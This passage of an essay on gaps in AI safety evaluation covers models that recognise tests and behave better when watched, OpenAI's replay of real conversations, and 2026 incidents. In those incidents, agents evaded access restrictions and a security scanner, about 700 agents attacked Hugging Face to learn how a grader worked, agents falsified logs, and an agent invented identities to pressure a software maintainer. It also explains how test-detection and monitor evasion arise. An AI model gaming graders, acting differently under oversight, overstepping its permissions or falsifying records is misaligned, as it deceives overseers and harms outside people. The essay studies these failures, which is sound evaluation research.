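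This makes sense, because a model that works out what the grader rewards will tend to earn more reward. But in many of the alignment tests, misbehaviour increased or stayed at a similar high rate during the same stage of training.

OpenAI then gave o3 its safety training, and the next table compares the model at the end of the capability stage with the released version. In the coding test, the task is impossible and the model may falsely claim to have finished it. In the question test, the model learns that a high score will lead to an unwelcome result, such as losing the ability it has just shown. In the log test, it has a goal that it can protect by falsifying records.

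| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released model | Misbehaviour, before | Misbehaviour, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Questions with a reason to underperform | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether safety training's apparent success in the log test meant that the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. A method that could distinguish these would be an advance in elicitation, and it might either overturn or confirm the 0.7% figure.

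Even written metagaming is easy to overlook. During training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever might be judging it. In METR's tests, GPT-5 sometimes attributed an evaluation to Redwood Research, and it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety. A monitor that searches for the word "test" will miss such remarks, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to find them.

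In real use, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. These low rates don't settle whether the model's good behaviour depends on expecting oversight, since the model may not write that expectation down. If its behaviour does depend on oversight, the model might behave worse for a customer whose privacy settings suggest that nobody keeps the logs. Training a model not to metagame could just teach it to hide the habit, so they want to develop better detectors while models still write down much of this reasoning.

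### When a model misjudges the test

A model may look worse in a test than it is if it tries to work out what its tester wants and guesses wrong. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The test checks whether an agent respects the warnings it comes across during a long task.

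All six models did worse in the test than in real attempts, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, they mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of test attempts and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. In the latter case, it presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions and ignored it.

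These figures alone could be misleading, because the attempts in which models guessed wrong may have been harder in other ways. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling them only that the situation was a test made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that what a model thinks a test measures can affect its score. This effect may not explain the whole gap between the test and real use, because the researchers could match the two kinds of situation only approximately.

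Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, may behave better when it expects a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put the model in a honeypot, a situation with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

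This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that simply mentioning a test changed nothing. But the two results may be compatible, because peralice's sentence also describes what the benchmark measures, which strongly hints at the objective.

Fable 5.2 had hardly cheated in most of peralice's other honeypots, and peralice briefly wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days, covered few situations and is, in peralice's words, "all very tentative". If the findings hold up, a tester who relied on honeypots would seriously overestimate how honest the model is.

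### Replaying real conversations

Instead of suppressing a model's suspicion, a tester can try to avoid arousing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses conversations that really happened. It works in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
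2. Let the unreleased model write the next reply in place of the old one.
3. Have an automated auditor search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for grading each kind of misbehaviour, then count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

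For example, if the graders find that the new model lies about its tools in 30 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. Few safety evaluations produce a prediction that anyone can check so directly.

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about tools. When they replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replays as tests, close to the 5.4% it labelled as tests among real conversations. It labelled nearly all of the traditional tests as tests.

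OpenAI compared the forecasts with its existing "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers looked at cases in which the rate of misbehaviour after release rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%. The older method got seven right, or 54%, about as many as tossing a coin. If the cases were independent, a coin would get at least 12 right with a probability of

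(13 + 1) / 2^13 ≈ 0.17%.

The simulation therefore almost certainly did better than chance. The size of its advantage over the older method is less certain, because the difference comes from five cases.

The comparison also includes only the categories that changed a lot, and a developer cannot know which those are until after release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories that changed a lot. Across all 20 categories, it came closer in only 11 and did no better overall on the scoring rule chosen in advance. A forecast of no change is hard to beat when most things stay the same, but it would never give a developer warning of a new problem.

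OpenAI registered the GPT-5.4 predictions in advance, but the researchers improved their method after the model's release and updated the predictions before looking at the results. They corrected some errors after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the advantage over Challenging Prompts should not count as a confirmed prediction. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to be useful for most common kinds of misbehaviour.

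### A calculator presented as a search

The simulation also revealed a behaviour that OpenAI had not been tracking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as a form of reward hacking. The answer might be correct, but a user could wrongly believe it came from a web source.

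When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.1's release after the fact, the automated audit found calculator hacking. Testing before the actual release had missed this failure, which a better method would have caught in the same model. But this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. It was also the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so they could not estimate how often the audit misses new kinds of misalignment.

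OpenAI could have replayed stored conversations before GPT-5.1 as well. The case is therefore better evidence that tests miss failures than that finding them required a technique no one could have foreseen.

Finding calculator hacking was easier than predicting its rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. To test this, they replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own release with GPT-5.4. The users' messages then matched those in the release, so any remaining difference had to come mainly from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve an environment more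 easily than they can predict what users will ask.

### Rare events, new uses and tools

Deployment Simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of producing it at least once (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000), but a product that handled 100 million conversations would produce about ten failures. OpenAI rightly presents the method as an addition to adversarial testing, which looks for situations where a rare failure is more likely.

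The method also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. A more capable model may attract different requests, and a new tool may allow misbehaviour that no old conversation could lead to. Each simulation covers only one reply, so it can miss a problem that develops as the user responds to the new model. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but most of its evidence comes from ChatGPT. The main study left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

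Tools are the hardest part to simulate. An agent working on a program may run hundreds of commands that depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

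To check the realism, OpenAI showed a separate model one real and one simulated version of the same piece of work and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% when it had all the extra help, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. These tests used about 120,000 pieces of coding work by OpenAI's own employees. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might be better at telling the two versions apart.

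Outside testers can't use a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate for conversations with models several generations older, and it would let an independent group roughly check a developer's claims about common misbehaviour in chat.

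### Each generation notices more

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* set out the company's three main approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. Infobae reports that, according to the company, each generation of its models is better at detecting tests. More powerful models more easily detect artificial data, contradictory tool responses, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

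OpenAI extended the warning to simulations built from real conversations, since a model may detect inconsistencies in the simulated tools. GPT-5.2 could hardly distinguish replayed chats from real ones, but later models may do better, especially in long tasks with many simulated commands, so the June results may not apply to them.

According to safety documentation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, so its written reasoning may be becoming less useful to testers just as they need it more. Neo Research also found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect safety tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

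Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview relied partly on the lack of warning signs during long use of earlier models. This evidence comes from real work, so a model's ability to recognise tests weakens it less than it weakens test results. But a model that expects to be monitored during real work could behave well for the same reason it would in a test.

A developer has to make its tests realistic enough that its newest model doesn't recognise them, and it often uses older models to simulate the surroundings. A team that retested a 2026 model in 2028 would have better simulators, while the model would be no better at spotting them. Such a retest could show that some models had behaved well only because they recognised the tests. It could also show that others had misbehaved more in the original tests than in use, as was the case in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

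## Failures found in use by long-running agents

OpenAI's simulations replay people's past conversations, so they reveal little about work that no earlier model could do. In 2026, several failures became apparent only when agents worked longer, in greater numbers or with more access than existing tests allowed. If most missed failures emerge this way, developers may learn more by changing test conditions than by inventing new elicitation methods.

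### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for a very long time and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI began using it internally on a limited scale, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not shown, and OpenAI withdrew access to it.

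One incident happened during an internal evaluation based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. A restriction on outside access should have stopped it, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in the restriction and posted its results. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method.

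In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. When a security scanner blocked the first attempt, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so.

OpenAI doesn't list the evaluations that missed this behaviour, but it says that tests intended for models that work for shorter periods may miss such failures, and that many safeguards check one action at a time. A 30-minute test can't show a model doing something that takes an hour. Even a failure that could happen at any moment has few chances to occur in a short test. If each action had a 0.1% chance of crossing a boundary, a test of 20 actions would show a failure about 2% of the time (1 − 0.999^20), while a run of 2,000 actions would contain one about 86% of the time. The real chance probably rises during a run, because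 a model that has been stuck for hours has tried all the permitted routes.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new adversarial evaluations and reports that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in use. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and trained the model to correct this. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.

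To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process that the model had permission to end, which was harmless only because it happened to time out. The replay also covered only known kinds of failure, so it was a weak test of whether the monitor would catch a new kind.

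A longer test with a blocked route and a conflicting instruction would probably have found the GitHub failure before it appeared in use. Such a test needs no new elicitation technique, but OpenAI had little reason to design one while its models gave up when blocked.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

On the day OpenAI published this account, it found evidence that its agents had been involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Those agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given security flaw in a program.

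Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

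To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag from the target program. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the program's security flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

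OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. The attack was therefore based on a false belief about the grader, and was an extreme case of the metagaming that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe.

The missing check also casts doubt on the capability scores. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, yet models have correctly answered 78% of all the tasks at least once. If both figures are right, some of those answers came from unintended methods.

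The evidence about the agents' motives is tentative. Analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and Wijk and colleagues had too little time to check the classifications carefully. By this count, 97 agents showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The difference matters to anyone redesigning the test, because hiding the solutions would not deter an agent that wants to learn about the scorer.

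Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but such refusals were rare. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Yet the attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched. Testing a random sample of agents would therefore have made the behaviour look uncommon, even though putting agents in contact with the group would have revealed it almost immediately.

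### Generous tests and early warnings

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

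No earlier test had deliberately combined these conditions, but they were hardly realistic. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do and had switched off its cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. These are standard ways to elicit a capability, but here they also brought out a harmful propensity that the test was not designed to score.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model had the harness and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. A tester using only those conditions would have needed over 100 times as many runs to see the same number of failures. Those conditions are right for estimating the risk to customers, but they would have been a poor way to predict what the model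 might do inside OpenAI.

Calling the behaviour "rare" also makes it sound more sudden than it was. In May, during training, agents that could not complete their tasks began leaving notes for one another. Around 26 May, an internal team saw this, along with internet access that OpenAI had not authorised. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. An outage in early July led to a wider investigation and some repairs, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

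Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. It had already had two months of smaller warnings before the attack, which one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called "a major warning shot".

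According to OpenAI, the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already had such monitoring in July, but used it mainly on internal coding work and not on research tests. That explains how the company could report no serious circumvention of safeguards in coding work while a much worse case went unnoticed in research tests. The claim about the new system was made with hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it, but it is plausible because the agents often wrote down exactly what they were doing.

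OpenAI also reviewed its training records. In a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common, as had the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. Some of this behaviour had earned the model a reward. The company could have found these trends before July without a new elicitation method, by reading records it already had.

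Re-reading records to find failures works only if the records are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the results of some actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small experiments, but the researchers could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different records. Auditors of a long run need at least one record that the agent cannot alter.

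### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, similar behaviour appeared at another organisation, mostly in another company's model, so the attack is harder to dismiss as a freak event. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent tries to solve a hacking challenge. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs. It had deliberately disabled the developers' cyber filters and given the models internet access, so the agents did not break out of the test environment, as Scientific American also notes.

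In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

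Agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs (8.2%). Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The table shows how often a smaller test would turn up no such action at these rates, if its runs were independent.

| Runs in the test | Chance of seeing nothing at Mythos 5's rate (21%) | At the average rate (8.2%) | At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate (2.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
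| 5 | 31% | 65% | 87% |
| 10 | 10% | 43% | 75% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 56% |
| 50 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 23% |

A team that ran GPT-5.6 Sol ten times would probably have seen no failures, and it would have needed about 100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs combined. Even if all 44 runs had come from one model, its failure rate could still be as high as about 7% by the 3/n rule.

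The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A single early failure may therefore have caused some of the others. When failures cluster like this, a small test is more likely to find none than if the failures were independent and had the same average rate. The clustering also makes the 21% figure for Mythos 5 an unreliable forecast for a new set of runs.

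As with ExploitGym, faulty tasks probably contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the limits of the test. But this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI also doesn't know to what extent the agent believed the people it contacted were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, its conduct is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

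More runs and closer monitoring would have been enough to find this failure, without any new method. General security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the team read through its runs for misconduct only after that alert. UK AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. Anything the audit finds will be a failure that the institute missed when it tested the model, and it will have been found without running the model again.

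### A release that internal tests stopped

Tests sometimes find this kind of failure before release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal.

The fault resembles those of the summer. In August, OpenAI promised to expand its evaluations of unauthorised actions and failures to respect operational boundaries, and to run alignment evaluations on models meant only for internal use. If tests of this kind caught the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had built a working safeguard in response to its July failures in about two months. The improvement would have come from knowing what to look for, without a new elicitation method.

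Public incidents probably make tests seem to fail more often than they do. A break-in at another company is hard to keep quiet, whereas a developer that finds a fault in an unreleased model can fix it without telling anyone. But the GPT-6.1 Astra case is only partial evidence that testing works, because the model overstepped its limits in front of the testers. A model that did so only when it expected no oversight could have passed the same tests.

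## How much future methods could still find

OpenAI can't count the failures its tests of GPT-6.1 Astra missed, but researchers can measure how much earlier improvements in elicitation methods added to test results and check whether those gains are shrinking. If they are, a developer could allow for future methods by leaving a margin below each danger threshold.

### Comparing a better method with a bigger model

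A web browser may raise a model's score on one benchmark by ten points, and a better prompt may raise its score on another by five. The two gains are hard to compare, because a point on one benchmark can be much harder to earn than a point on the other. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

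1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its score without the new method.
2. Measure its score with the method.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the method would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples uses the math problems in GSM8K. A model generates 100 solutions to each problem, and a copy of the model trained to judge whether solutions are correct picks which one to submit. With this method, a version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters outscored a fine-tuned version with 175 billion. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the compute-equivalent gain is more than 26. Training the judge used about 0.05% of the original training computation, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce.

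Published results don't always include such a convenient pair of models. In a later experiment, researchers trained the judge to check every step of a solution and not just the final answer, which raised the score by about 8 points from 52%. A model trained with roughly 200 times as much computation scored 72% without this change, a rise of 20 points. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of training computation, the 8 points are worth

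200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times as much computation. This gain came on top of an earlier method, so it is closer to what a future method might add to today's.

Most of the methods in the review had a gain of more than 5, and some had more than 20. Those that needed fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. But the gains were often confined to particular tasks. Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, had a gain of more than 20 on math and factual questions. It showed no significant improvement at translation, even though it could also use a translation system.

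The individual figures are unreliable. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from the papers that introduced each method, whose authors may have picked benchmarks that suited their method. Some of the larger models were also poorly trained for their size, which made them easier to match and exaggerated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Data from newer models gave lower estimates of that gain.

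When larger models barely improve on a benchmark, any method can look enormously valuable. For one set of math problems, the straight-line calculation gave a gain of 1,200,000 for fine-tuning on scientific papers and taking the most common of many answers. Davidson and colleagues concede that some of these estimates seem implausibly high. Many agents have no C′, because a model with nothing to run programs on can't run them, however much extra training it gets.

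The figures also don't show how much remains to be found. Three methods with a gain of 5 each would have a combined gain of 125 if their gains multiplied. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish, but they had too little data to check, and they left open whether the total has a ceiling. A later attempt to forecast the total, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, opens with a disclaimer that it contains a lot of guesswork. The review is good evidence that cheap methods have often improved models as much as a large increase in training would, but it is much weaker evidence about a model whose testers already use those methods.

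### What METR could add to GPT-4

METR (2024) measured the effect of its own elicitation work by giving a series of agents 195 tasks, such as repairing a broken server or building a simple web service. With the same basic harness, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's further training and 30% after it. METR then added tools, improved the prompts and trained a separate model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the score from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

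For someone testing the released GPT-4, only the eight points METR gained count as an elicitation gap, because the released model already included OpenAI's training. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. Two publicly available agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest harness with the same model, so it was easier to underestimate GPT-4 by accident than to improve on a competent setup.

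The eight-point estimate could be too low. METR had no access to the model's weights and did not try obvious techniques such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations. Its tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for easy improvement. But METR chose tasks at a difficulty that would show differences between these agents, which may have inflated the gains.

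Project Naptime's twentyfold gain with GPT-4 Turbo in the same year was probably due in large part to its low starting point. Meta's original test allowed the model only one reply, while METR's simplest agent could already run commands and respond to the results. An eight-point margin for better elicitation would have been more than enough for METR's test but far too small for Meta's.

METR gave each attempt up to 500,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance had levelled off by that limit, so a higher one would have added little in 2024.

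### Scores that keep rising with more tokens

By 2026, larger token budgets had begun to make a large difference to test results. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on hacking tests that allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI ran the tests alongside Irregular, which also evaluates models' cyber skills. Older models gained less from the larger budgets, but models released since November 2025 kept solving more tasks as the budget grew. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

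The success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so the larger runs might cost about $250 each. That would be expensive for a tester making several attempts at each of hundreds of tasks, but cheap for a criminal with one valuable target.

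Whether performance levels off as the token budget grows depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared token budgets on seven benchmarks, using up to 12 models. In the table, a model counts as still improving if its score at the token limit was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

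| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Limit in the study | Average gain above the usual budget | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly newer ones |
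| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Some |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Not given | 50 million | Not given | All ten |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | Not given | 100 million | Not given | Three of five |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Where the usual budget was a range, the gain is measured from its upper end, so a tester who used the lower end would have missed more.

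A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. On HealthBench, extra tokens hardly helped, but letting a model submit several answers raised its best result by about 14 points. Splitting the same total budget into ten separate attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. Those figures count the best answer, which a patient usually couldn't identify, but they show that a curve can be flat for one way of spending tokens and rise for another.

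Most unsuccessful attempts on HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. A harness that made the model try a different approach might do better. McFadyen and colleagues used only one fairly simple harness and present their results as a conservative lower bound.

Budget limits affect long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that models need roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens. The paper also estimates the length of hacking task that the most capable models complete 80% of the time. That length rose from about two hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

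The 14-hour estimate may be unreliable, because the longest task in AISI's suite of short hacking tasks took only 12 hours when AISI described the suite earlier in the year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 already succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time with a 2.5-million-token budget, so the suite is too easy to show how much a larger budget would improve their results.

The Last Ones is harder, but the evidence is mixed on whether Mythos Preview levels off there. When AISI first tested the model on its simulated networks, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues studied a newer version, which levelled off within that limit after completing, on average, most of the attack's 32 steps.

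As with Naptime, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. Giving a model more tokens is a known method, so these results don't directly support the argument about unforeseen methods. METR was right that 500,000 tokens were enough for its agents in 2024, but a tester who kept that limit in 2026 would badly underestimate the newest models' hacking ability. Better harnesses may explain part of the change, since AISI could not precisely separate their effect from that of the models.

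### Steady gains or occasional jumps

In the discussion that followed Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap*, one participant described two possible futures for elicitation. In the first, gains are predictable, each improvement in harnesses adds less than the last, and a new harness rarely doubles the performance of a well-tested model. In the second, gains are unpredictable, methods routinely give very different results, some models gain tenfold while others gain nothing, and nobody can say how much the best undiscovered method would add.

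The average gain from new methods doesn't show whether gains are steady or come in rare, large jumps. Suppose every new method adds two points to a model's score. The average would be the same if 19 methods out of 20 added nothing and the twentieth added 40 points. If a developer leaves a margin of 15 points and five new methods appear, steady gains would total ten points and stay within the margin. With rare jumps, there is a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) that at least one of the five methods adds 40 points and exceeds the margin.

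To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would have to try each new method on models that others had already tested hard, and record every result, including trials where the method failed. They would also need to know how much effort had gone into the earlier tests. If 60 independent trials produced no jump, the upper limit on the rate of jumps would be about 5%, as in the proposed retest of 60 safety results. Forecasts made before each trial would show whether researchers can predict the gains.

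No representative record exists of how much new elicitation methods improve results. Davidson and colleagues reviewed published methods, and researchers seldom publish methods that don't work. METR recorded a modest gain, but only for one family of models and one set of tasks. The 2026 results cover more models but mainly vary the budget within one type of harness. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness produced a very large gain, but the original harness had deleted reasoning that the model was trained to keep.

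The clearest jump is still from 2022, when adding one sentence to the prompt more than quadrupled text-davinci-002's score on a set of arithmetic problems. Testers had not yet tried very hard to elicit reasoning from such models, and it would be surprising if such a simple prompt had the same effect now. The evidence therefore leans towards modest gains for models whose abilities testers have already tried hard to elicit, but it is far too weak to rule out a jump in one case out of 20. Finding that jumps are common would also be useful, because it would give developers a good reason to leave larger margins or proceed more slowly.

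### Counting kinds of failure that nobody has reported

Statisticians have ways to estimate what a sample has missed. One of them, the Good–Turing estimate, is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 failure reports by kind and finds that 12 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next report describes a new kind is approximately

n₁/N = 12/1,000 = 1.2%,

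where n₁ is the number of kinds that appear once and N is the number of reports.

To see why, we can remove one of the 1,000 reports at random. The chance that the remaining 999 contain nothing like it is 12 in 1,000, because only 12 reports have no match among the others. The next report to arrive will be compared with 1,000 reports instead of 999, so the chance that it is unlike any of them is almost the same.

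The 1.2% estimate is the share of future reports that will describe a new kind of failure, not the number of new kinds. That share might come from one fairly common failure or thousands of very rare ones. The estimate also doesn't account for severity, so a misplaced comma counts as much as an attempt to steal data.

A related formula estimates how many new kinds the next batch of reports will contain. Suppose that, besides the 12 kinds that appear once, five appear twice, three appear three times, one appears four times and none appears more often in a smaller set of reports. For another batch of the same size, the estimate is

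12 − 5 + 3 − 1 = 9 new kinds.

For a batch t times as large, the estimate is 12t − 5t² + 3t³ − t⁴. With t = 10, this gives −7,380 new kinds, which is impossible. The formula works for a modest amount of further data but fails when a developer uses it to extrapolate from a small beta test to years of use.

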